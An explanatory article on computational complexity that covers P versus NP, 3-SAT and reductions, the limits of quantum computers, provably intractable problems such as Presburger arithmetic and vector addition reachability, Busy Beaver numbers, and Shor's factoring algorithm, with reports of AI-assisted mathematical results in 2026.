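# Limits of quantum computers, provably hard problems, and how much faster intelligence would help

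## What makes a problem hard for a computer

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources computers need to solve problems. It grew out of work in the 1930s by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church. They showed that some problems can't be solved by an algorithm, a precise list of instructions that a machine can carry out. Once computers became common in the 1960s, researchers turned to the problems that do have algorithms and asked how long the best ones take. Their findings bear on whether any problem would still be hard for an artificial intelligence that thought a million times faster than any machine today, or for a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles instead of ordinary bits.

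For some hard problems, mathematicians have proved that no machine can do much better. For others, including most of the famous ones, the evidence for such a limit is indirect, and much of it depended on a conjecture that AI systems refuted in October 2026.

### Instances, running time and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions that share a form, and each question is called an instance. For example, searching mazes is a problem, and any particular maze is an instance (Scott Aaronson, *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, 2008). The size of an instance, written n, is the amount of information needed to specify it, such as the number of corridors in a maze or digits in a number.

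An algorithm's worst-case running time is the number of basic steps it takes on the hardest instance of size n. A problem's time complexity is the worst-case running time of the best algorithm that exists for it, whether or not anyone has found that algorithm. Any algorithm that solves the problem gives an upper bound on its complexity. A lower bound is much harder to get because it requires a proof that covers every possible algorithm.

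What matters most is how the running time grows with n. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. In exponential growth n sits in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second the two compare like this:

| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 microseconds | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
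| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

For n from 2 to 9, the exponential algorithm is the faster of the two, but at n = 100 it takes 40 trillion years. A machine with a speed factor of s performs s times as many steps per second, which divides every time in the table by s. A speed factor of a million would reduce the 40 trillion years to 40 million.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of its input, n. This is a convention, and Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such algorithms are rare, though, and the convention is useful because it largely doesn't depend on the hardware. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational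 Complexity Theory*, a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time, can simulate a modern computer in at most roughly the cube of the time. The cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so the simulation of an efficient algorithm is also efficient. Quantum computers are the one serious candidate for a machine that a Turing machine can't simulate efficiently.

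A running time is subexponential if it grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every fixed c above zero, though it may still grow faster than every polynomial. The fastest known method for splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors on an ordinary computer is subexponential but slower than polynomial, taking roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps.

### 3-SAT, a standard hard problem

A logic puzzle called 3-satisfiability, or 3-SAT, shows where exponential cost comes from. An instance is a formula over variables that can each be true or false. The formula consists of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Here is an instance with three clauses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives with other letters:

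(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Each clause rules out one of the eight assignments. The left clause fails only when all three variables are false, the middle one only when x and z are true and y is false, and the right one only when x is false and y and z are true. The other five assignments satisfy all three clauses, so the answer is yes. For example, setting x and y to true works whether z is true or false. Eight cases are easy to check by hand, but n variables give 2ⁿ cases, and for n = 1,000 that number has 302 digits.

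Checking a proposed assignment stays easy at any size, since it only means reading each clause and seeing whether one of its three parts is true. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a certificate, such as a satisfying assignment, that a machine can check in polynomial time. A no answer to 3-SAT has no obvious short certificate, because it would have to rule out every assignment. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether NP contains any others is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

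Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B yields a fast one for A. For example, 3-SAT reduces to the independent set problem, which is to decide whether a network of points and links contains k points with no link between any two of them. The reduction draws a triangle of linked points for each clause, labels its corners with the three parts of the clause, and links any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as x and not x. The formula above becomes a network of nine points and fifteen links, and the question becomes whether three of the points have no links among themselves. Three such points must come from different triangles, so they pick out one part of each clause, and because no two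 of them contradict each other, a single assignment makes them all true. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the formula makes at least one corner of every triangle true, and choosing one true corner from each triangle gives three unlinked points, since true corners cannot contradict each other.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, and Cook's paper also covered 3-SAT. Richard Karp listed 21 such problems in 1972, and theorists now know thousands, including route planning, map colouring and finding short mathematical proofs. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time.

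### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state assigns to each of the values 0 and 1 an amplitude, a number like a probability except that it can be negative. Measuring the qubit yields 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and leaves the qubit in that state. A qubit with some amplitude on both values is in a superposition. When several operations follow one another, different routes can lead to the same outcome. Their amplitudes add, so a positive one can cancel a negative one, which physicists call interference. Aaronson illustrates this with an operation that turns a definite 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. After one application, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. After two applications with no measurement in between, the two routes that lead back to 0 have amplitudes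 of ½ and −½, which cancel, so the measurement always gives 1.

A set of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of 0s and 1s. A quantum computer could therefore put 1,000 qubits into a superposition of every assignment to a 1,000-variable formula and evaluate the formula across the whole superposition. This is the basis for the popular claim that a quantum computer tries all the answers to a puzzle at once. But a measurement returns only one outcome. Measuring at that point would give a random assignment, which probably wouldn't satisfy the formula. A person could do as well by tossing coins to pick an assignment and then checking it.

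To outperform a classical algorithm, a quantum algorithm must make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up. Its designer has to arrange this without knowing which answers are right. In 1994, Peter Shor found a way to do it for factoring, using a repeating pattern that factoring problems contain. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in 3-SAT formulas, and for a search with no structure, Grover's algorithm only reduces the number of steps to about the square root of what a classical search needs.

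### How the classes fit together

P and NP are complexity classes, sets of all the problems solvable (or, for NP, checkable) within a stated budget. Four more complete the basic map. BQP contains the yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with a chance of error of at most one third on every instance; repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as anyone likes. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE exponential memory. They nest as follows, where ⊆ means that every problem in the class on its left is also in the class on its right:

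P ⊆ BQP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ EXPSPACE

A quantum computer can do whatever an ordinary one can, so BQP includes P. BQP lies inside PSPACE because an ordinary computer can calculate the outcome probabilities of a quantum computation by adding up the contributions of its possible paths one at a time, reusing the same memory for each, though this takes exponentially long. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because m bits of memory have only 2ᵐ possible contents, so a program confined to them either stops within about that many steps or loops forever. EXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE because a machine cannot fill more memory than it has steps to write in.

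NP contains P, and it lies within PSPACE because a machine can test one certificate after another, reusing the same memory each time. No one has proved whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every NP problem, or whether NP includes every problem they can solve efficiently, the class BQP.

No one has proved that any of the four links in the chain is strict, meaning that the larger class contains problems the smaller one doesn't. But P is known to be strictly smaller than EXPTIME, and PSPACE strictly smaller than EXPSPACE. Both facts follow from the hierarchy theorems of 1965, which show that a large enough increase in time or memory always makes more problems solvable. At least one of the three links between P and EXPTIME must therefore be strict, but nobody knows which. P might still equal PSPACE. If it does, 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, and quantum computers have at most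 a polynomial advantage on yes-or-no problems. Because BQP lies within PSPACE, which is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, there are problems in EXPSPACE that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can solve.

Undecidable problems lie beyond every class in the chain. No algorithm solves them correctly on all instances, however long it runs. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

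### Four kinds of evidence that a problem is hard

The strongest evidence that a problem is hard is an unconditional lower bound. This is a proof, with no unproved assumptions, that any algorithm for the problem needs at least a certain amount of time or memory. Examples include the hierarchy theorems and the proofs that certain generalised board games take exponential time to solve.

Other lower bounds are equally rigorous but hold only in a restricted model of computation. In the query model, also called the black-box model, an algorithm can access its input only by looking up entries, and its cost is the number of lookups. *Quantum complexity*, a set of lecture notes from RWTH Aachen, proves that a quantum algorithm in this model needs on the order of 2^(n/2) lookups to tell whether a formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that read the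 formula's clauses and exploit what they find there, as real algorithms can. The result is still important because, according to Aaronson in 2008, the black-box model covered every quantum algorithm then known.

Conditional limits assume a conjecture. For instance, if P and NP differ, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a limit is only as secure as its conjecture, and conjectures do fail. Hundreds of papers had started from the exponential time hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

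Often the only evidence that a problem is hard is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for it. Quanta Magazine gives the example of the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Every known algorithm for it takes exponential time. This sort of evidence has misled people before. In 1965 Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time method for pairing off a large group in which each person will accept only some of the others, a problem that seems to require searching through all possible pairings. Testing whether a number is prime looks just as hard and also turned out to be easy. The evidence is stronger for the Hamiltonian path problem than it was for those two because it is NP-complete, so every failed attempt to find a fast algorithm for any of the thousands of NP-complete problems counts as evidence that it is hard. Most researchers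 suspect that these problems are hard, but a proof would have to identify what distinguishes them from pairing and prime testing, and no one has done that.

### The cost of solving and the time to discovery

The difficulty discussed so far is the amount of computation an instance needs once the best method is known. The time people or machines take to discover that method is separate, and one can be large while the other is small. Mathematicians had studied prime numbers for centuries before Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published, in 2004, the first polynomial-time test for primality that never errs, yet the test itself runs quickly. For perfect chess, the method is obvious, but working through every line of play would take 10⁶⁰ steps on an ordinary board, by Aaronson's rough figure. There may also be problems with efficient programs that take exponential effort to find.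 The mathematician Gil Kalai raised this possibility with Aaronson in connection with programs that imitate human conversation.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how easily the two get mixed up. Bernhard Riemann proposed this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and attempts to prove it failed for 167 years. It was hard in the everyday sense but not in the complexity sense, because it is a single yes-or-no question. A program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" must answer it correctly in one step, and all the difficulty lay in finding out which. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude after about six weeks of work, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He released the proof on 20 November 2026, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the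 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct a day later.

Hardness is a property of families of questions, and one question can belong to several families. Aaronson gives the example of asking whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself. Most people have trouble with this as a case of "is this large number composite?" but not as a case of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?" The same distinction applies to finding proofs. Deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, and going through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates of 1,000 bits would take longer than the stars will last. But the worst-case time for proof search in general sets no minimum on the time it takes to find one particular proof. Alpöge and Claude found the formal proof of the Riemann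 hypothesis, which runs to about 17 million lines, without going through all the shorter candidates.

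## Problems proved to be intractable or unsolvable

Most of the unconditional limits on general-purpose computers are proved by diagonalisation, a technique that Alan Turing used in 1936. Mathematicians assume that a program with some ability exists, then use it as part of a second program whose behaviour contradicts that assumption. This shows that some problems have no algorithm and, when the programs' running time is limited, that others have no fast algorithm.

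### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In its modern form, Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p halts on x.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that p halts, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that p runs forever, D stops.
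3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases.
4. H was supposed to be right about every program, so it can't exist.

The proof makes no assumption about how H works or how fast it runs, so a larger speed factor doesn't help. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but waiting can't confirm that a program never halts, because one that is still running after a year could stop later.

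In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now called Rice's theorem. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program computes rather than how its text is written, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a program T could detect whether any given program outputs the number 7 on at least one input. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, we could write a new program that runs p on x, discards any output, and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when p halts on x, so T would solve the halting problem.

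The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, or about a limited run, such as whether it stops within a thousand steps. Some writers have applied it to the question of whether anyone can verify how an AI system will behave.

### Adding a clock

Now suppose programs have a limit of 2ⁿ steps on inputs of length n. A program called Flip takes the text of a program p and simulates p running on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If p answers yes within the limit, Flip answers no. Otherwise, Flip answers yes. Flip always finishes. Simulating a program takes longer than running it, but the overhead is small enough that Flip needs fewer than 3ⁿ steps once n is large.

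Suppose a program Q gave the same answers as Flip in under 2ⁿ steps. When Flip is given the text of Q, its simulation reaches Q's answer before the step budget runs out. Flip then gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that the two programs agree. Q might be fast only on long inputs, but its text can be made long enough by adding comments, which don't change what Q does. The problem that Flip solves therefore has an algorithm that takes 3ⁿ steps but none that takes under 2ⁿ.

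This is an instance of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. In general, multiplying a time limit by slightly more than its logarithm makes new problems solvable. A smaller increase is enough for memory, because simulating a program increases memory use by only a constant factor. Under the space hierarchy theorem, any increase in the memory limit's rate of growth, such as from n to n log n, makes new problems solvable.

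Flip's problem, from the hierarchy theorem, is contrived, but in 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer found a way to carry its hardness over to problems people were already studying, as Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002) recount in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*. They showed that every problem solvable within some large budget reduces to the problem of interest. Flip's problem is one of these, so a fast algorithm for the problem of interest would give a fast algorithm for Flip's problem, and no such algorithm exists. The reduction has to keep its output short. If it turns an instance of size n into one of size n², a lower bound of 2ⁿ for Flip's problem becomes only 2^(√n) for the other.

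### A ladder of provably hard problems

Generalised chess asks whether White can force a win from a given position on an n by n board with any number of pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is complete for EXPTIME, in the same sense that 3-SAT is complete for NP. A program can solve it in exponential time by listing every arrangement of the pieces and working backwards from the checkmates. There are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, since each square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. Exponential time is also necessary, because Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to set up positions in which the play encodes any exponential-time computation.

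The next level includes a problem about regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, such as "either a or b, repeated any number of times". Meyer and Stockmeyer added a squaring operation, which stands for a pattern followed by itself. Ten nested squarings stand for 1,024 copies, so a short expression can describe very long strings. In 1972 they proved that deciding whether two such expressions describe the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete. For a machine with exponential memory, they showed how to write an expression that describes every string except the records of a successful run. This expression describes all strings exactly when the machine has no successful run, so comparing it with an expression that plainly describes all strings determines whether the machine has one.

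Deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic are true takes even more time. These statements are about whole numbers and use addition but not multiplication, together with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". One such statement is that every number is either the sum of two equal numbers or one more than such a sum. Mojżesz Presburger gave an algorithm for deciding these statements in 1929. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm takes doubly exponential time, at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a constant above zero. If c is 1, that exceeds 10¹⁵⁰ steps at n = 9. If the statements can also use multiplication, no algorithm can decide them all.

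For some decidable problems, no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound the running time. One is deciding whether any string matches a given star-free expression, which is a regular expression that allows "not" but has no operation for unlimited repetition. Stockmeyer proved this in his 1974 doctoral thesis, *The Complexity of Decision Problems in Automata Theory and Logic*.

The reachability problem for vector addition systems is harder still. A vector addition system has several counters, each holding a whole number that can't go below zero, and a fixed list of moves. A move might add 2 to one counter and subtract 1 from another. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of moves leads from one given setting of the counters to another. Researchers use these systems to model threads in a computer program, molecules in a reaction and organisms in a population.

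Measuring the difficulty of reachability requires a new scale, the Ackermann function. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) defines it using a sequence of functions that begins with F₁(n) = 2n. Each later function applies the one before it n times, starting from 1, so F₂(n) is 2ⁿ and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function's value at n is Fₙ(n), which is 2, 4 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and a tower of 65,536 twos for n = 4.

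Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that the reachability problem for vector addition systems is at least as hard as every problem in EXPSPACE, and Ernst Mayr found an algorithm for it in 1981. In *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019), Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved that the problem can be solved in Ackermann time. Czerwiński and Orlikowski, and independently Leroux, then proved that no algorithm can solve it in much less time.

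That lower bound was hard to prove because a vector addition system can't test whether a counter is zero. Counters with such a test can imitate any computer. Czerwiński and Orlikowski found a way to imitate the test for counters that never exceed some huge number M. They pair each counter c with a partner, so that the two always add up to M. To test c, the system moves up to M units from the partner to c and then up to M units back, subtracting 1 from a reserve for each unit moved. It can move the full 2M units only if c was zero at the start. The reserve starts at 2M for each test to be made, so it ends at zero only if the tested counter was zero every time. The target setting requires the reserve to end at zero.

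The complexity of reachability depends heavily on the number of counters. With numbers written in binary, the problem is NP-complete for one counter and PSPACE-complete for two. For larger fixed numbers of counters, the exact complexity is unknown. According to *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026), the best upper bound for d counters is level d of the F hierarchy, while the best lower bound is a level that grows in proportion to d/2.

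### Where proved quantum hardness begins

All of these problems are provably outside P, and those that need exponential memory are provably outside BQP too. An ordinary computer can simulate T quantum steps with memory polynomial in T, so a problem that needs exponential memory also needs exponentially many quantum steps. This argument applies to regular expressions with squaring and to every other EXPSPACE-complete problem.

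Stockmeyer and Meyer give a stronger version. Even with a separate quantum circuit designed for each input length, the number of gates needed for Presburger arithmetic must grow exponentially.

The argument does not cover generalised chess, because nobody has proved that the game needs more than polynomial memory. A fast quantum algorithm for it would put all of EXPTIME inside BQP. Since BQP lies inside PSPACE, EXPTIME and PSPACE would then be equal. Few researchers expect that, but no theorem rules it out.

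Theorists can't even prove the corresponding limit for ordinary computers that toss coins. The class BPP contains the problems such machines solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. BPP lies inside BQP, so a proof that chess is outside BQP would also show that BPP is smaller than EXPTIME. In June 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) cited placing BPP in subexponential time as an example of an unsolved problem that should be vastly simpler than P versus NP.

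| Problem | Proved cost | Outside P? | Outside BQP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised chess | Exponential time | Proved | Not proved |
| Equivalence of regular expressions with squaring | Exponential memory | Proved | Proved |
| Presburger arithmetic | At least doubly exponential time | Proved | Proved |
| Emptiness of star-free expressions | More than any fixed stack of exponentials | Proved | Proved |
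| Reachability in vector addition systems | Ackermann time | Proved | Proved |
| Halting problem | No algorithm | Proved | Proved |

Undecidable problems stay undecidable for quantum computers because ordinary computers can simulate them. The simulation may take exponentially longer, but undecidability doesn't depend on running time. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, an ordinary computer could solve it by simulating the quantum computer, which Turing proved impossible. This assumes an ordinary computer can calculate the numbers that describe the quantum operations. Otherwise, a designer could encode the answers in the digits of those numbers.

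### A short formula and a circuit the size of the universe

Even if a problem's running time must grow exponentially, the exponential may grow so slowly that it stays small for any instance people are likely to meet. Stockmeyer's thesis ruled out this possibility for a logic called WS1S, the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor. Its formulas describe the whole numbers from 0 upwards and finite sets of them. They can state that one number comes directly after another or that a number belongs to a set, and can combine such statements using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For example, one true formula states that every nonempty finite set has a largest member. Algorithms for deciding whether these formulas are true have existed since about 1960, but, as with star-free expressions, no fixed stack of exponentials bounds their running time.

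Stockmeyer and Meyer use a 63-symbol version of WS1S with decimal numbers and comparison signs. They prove that any circuit that correctly decides which formulas of up to 610 symbols are true has more than 10¹²⁵ gates, where each gate combines two bits into one. They calculate that the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ protons, even tightly packed.

The proof counts gates because running time is a poor measure of difficulty when the inputs have a maximum length. A machine could store the answer to every formula in a table and look each one up about as fast as it could read the formula. A gate count includes the size of any such table. It also covers computers that reuse their gates, because a machine with G gates that runs for T clock cycles does the work of a circuit with G × T gates. A small machine could therefore decide the formulas only by running for an immense time.

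The proof starts from a counting argument by Claude Shannon. There are 2^(2^m) ways to assign yes or no to every string of m bits, and far fewer small circuits, so most of these assignments need enormous circuits. Stockmeyer and Meyer take m to be about 430, put the assignments in a fixed order, and pick the first one that needs a circuit larger than a certain size. For any string x of m bits, they can write a WS1S formula of at most 610 symbols that is true exactly when this assignment assigns yes to x.

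Suppose a circuit with at most 10¹²⁵ gates could decide such formulas. Adding about 200 billion gates to turn x into the matching formula would give a circuit that computes the chosen assignment with fewer gates than the assignment requires, which is impossible. Like Turing's proof, this one doesn't depend on how the supposed circuit works.

Nearly the same bound holds for circuits that use random bits and may err on any input with probability up to one third, which need more than 10¹²⁵ gates for formulas of up to 614 symbols. For quantum circuits, Stockmeyer and Meyer prove that the number of gates grows exponentially but give no specific figure. They could turn a circuit with random bits into an ordinary one with little increase in size, but knew of no comparable way to convert a quantum circuit. They expected a direct proof to work for formulas a few thousand symbols long but had not tried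 to write one.

### Busy Beaver

The smallest hard cases of the halting problem come from tiny Turing machines. A Turing machine follows a table that lists, for each internal state and each symbol it may read, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. There are finitely many tables with n states and two symbols, so there is a longest run among the machines that halt when started on a tape of zeros. The number of steps in that run is the Busy Beaver number S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

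No algorithm can compute the Busy Beaver number S(n) for every n. If one could, it would decide whether any n-state machine halts, since a machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. Any larger number would work too, so no computable function can stay above S(n). In fact, S(n) eventually exceeds every computable function.

Individual values of the Busy Beaver function can sometimes be proved, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had established the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which the proof-checking program Coq verified.

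There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Discarding redundant ones left 181,385,789, and the proof establishes whether each of these halts. Most of the effort went into proving that machines run forever. The main method is to find a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave. No general method worked for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the whole proof into Lean, a project that began with Claude's help, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

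The sixth value is vastly larger. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, found a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. In this notation 2↑↑b is a tower of b twos, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Even the much smaller 2022 record had more digits than the universe has atoms (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 six-state machines as undecided, counting equivalent ones once. Whether one of them, Antihydra, ever halts depends on a question similar to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when someone repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. A probabilistic argument suggests that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, a system built on Google's Gemini found and formally proved previously undocumented rules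 for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). The rules compress many steps into one, but they don't settle whether any of the 11 machines halts.

A machine with more states can encode famous questions. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis implies that this machine runs forever.

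A machine can also search for contradictions in mathematics. The standard axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added, which makes no difference here. A program can list every proof in ZF and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program never halts, but ZF can't prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

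This puts an upper limit on the Busy Beaver values that ZF can prove. Suppose the program fits on a machine with n states and ZF could prove the value of S(n). ZF could also prove, by a finite calculation, that the machine was still running after S(n) steps. It would then follow in ZF that the machine never halts, and hence that ZF is consistent, but ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit Turing machine whose behavior the standard axioms can't settle. It had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states, and in October 2026 four further improvements, three of them made with help from ChatGPT or Claude, reduced that to 215. The Busy Beaver values that ZF can't prove therefore begin between 6 and 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's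 *Logical independence*. Aaronson conjectures that they begin at 20 states or fewer. Mathematicians could prove more values by adopting stronger axioms, but by the same argument, every sound system whose axioms a program can list leaves some values unprovable.

### Easy instances, approximations and stored answers

An exponential lower bound usually means that every correct program takes at least cⁿ steps on infinitely many inputs, for some c above 1, so most inputs could still be easy. For WS1S, Stockmeyer and Meyer can prove only that a circuit still needs at least 10¹²⁴ gates if it errs on at most 10¹²¹ of the 610-symbol formulas, a negligible share of them. They call the question of how common the hard formulas are "wide open". Hard cases were rare among the five-state Turing machines. After the simple loops were removed, a single technique settled more than 99.87% of the remaining machines.

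These theorems also concern exact answers. A chess program can find strong moves without knowing whether the position is a forced win, and the hardness of generalised chess does not limit how well it plays. But for some problems, even a rough answer cannot be computed in general. No algorithm can produce an upper bound on S(n) for every n, even a very loose one, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

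If inputs have a maximum size and someone has already worked out the answers, a computer can look them up, which avoids any bound on running time. For Busy Beaver, one number can replace the whole table of answers. Anyone who knows that S(5) is 47,176,870 can decide whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. Researchers did not establish that number until 2024, more than 60 years after Radó defined the function.

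## What quantum computers speed up and what stays hard for them

Quantum computers are exponentially faster than the best known ordinary methods in two main areas, factoring large numbers and simulating quantum systems. Nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems, or for several classes of problems that are probably harder.

### Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm factors a number N by finding a period. It starts with a whole number a, smaller than N, that shares no factor with N except 1. Dividing the powers a⁰, a¹, a² and so on by N gives a sequence of remainders that eventually returns to 1 and repeats. The period r is the number of terms in one cycle. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on, so r is 4.

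The factors follow from the period. Since aʳ leaves a remainder of 1, N divides aʳ − 1. If r is even, this equals (a^(r/2) − 1) × (a^(r/2) + 1), and usually each bracket shares a different factor with N. An ordinary computer can find those factors quickly with Euclid's method for greatest common divisors. In the example, 7² leaves a remainder of 4, and 4 − 1 and 4 + 1 are the factors 3 and 5. Some choices of a fail, such as a = 14 for N = 15, which has a period of 2 but gives only the factors 1 and 15. When N is the product of two different odd primes, at least half of the choices work, so a few attempts are usually enough.

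No ordinary computer can find r quickly when N is large. RSA encryption, which depends on factoring being hard, commonly uses 2,048-bit numbers, and their periods can have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer finds the period in the following steps, here with N = 15, a = 7 and a first register of four qubits:

1. Put the first register into an equal superposition of the 16 values of x from 0 to 15.
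2. Compute the remainder of 7ˣ in a second register, so that each x is paired with its own remainder.
3. Measure the second register. Suppose the result is 4. The first register is now in a superposition of 2, 6, 10 and 14, the values of x that give 4.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first register.
5. Measure the first register. The result is 0, 4, 8 or 12, with equal probability.
6. Divide the result by 16 and simplify. Both 4/16 = 1/4 and 12/16 = 3/4 have the period, 4, as their denominator. A result of 8 suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and 0 reveals nothing. In those cases, run the algorithm again.

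Without the Fourier transform, the last measurement would give 2, 6, 10 or 14 at random. Another run would probably produce a different remainder in step 3 and so a different set of four numbers, so repeating the run would not reveal the spacing within each set.

An amplitude is a complex number, which behaves like an arrow with a length and a direction. For each x and each possible result y, the transform turns x's arrow by xy/16 of a full circle and adds a share of it to y's amplitude. For y = 4, the arrows from 2, 6, 10 and 14 are all turned by half a circle, so they add up. For y = 1, they are turned by 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so they cancel. A different remainder in step 3 would change the direction of the arrows for y = 4, but they would still all point the same way.

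The example works out exactly because 4 divides 16. In general, the first register needs about twice as many qubits as N has bits, and the arrows almost line up at values close to the ideal ones. An ordinary calculation with continued fractions then recovers r. Most of the steps go into computing the powers of a, but repeated squaring keeps this to a few thousand multiplications for a 2,048-bit number. The total number of steps grows roughly as n³ for an n-bit number. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the argument for RSA-2048, from the reduction to period finding through to the recovery of the factors.

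The interference is useful because the inputs that share an output are evenly spaced, with the same spacing for every output. The discrete logarithm problem, on which elliptic-curve encryption depends, has a similar regularity in two dimensions, and Shor's method solves it too. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. The exponential speedup is over the best method known for them, and it could shrink if someone finds a faster one.

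### Simulating quantum systems

In the early 1980s the physicist Richard Feynman proposed using quantum machines to simulate quantum physics. Describing 100 particles with two states each can take 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. A system of 100 qubits also has 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, so it can represent the particles' state directly.

A simulation divides time into short intervals. Each force in a typical system acts on only a few particles at once, so a few quantum gates can imitate its effect over one interval. Applying the gates for each force in turn approximates the forces' combined effect, and shorter intervals improve the approximation. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that the number of gates grows only polynomially with the number of particles and the length of time simulated.

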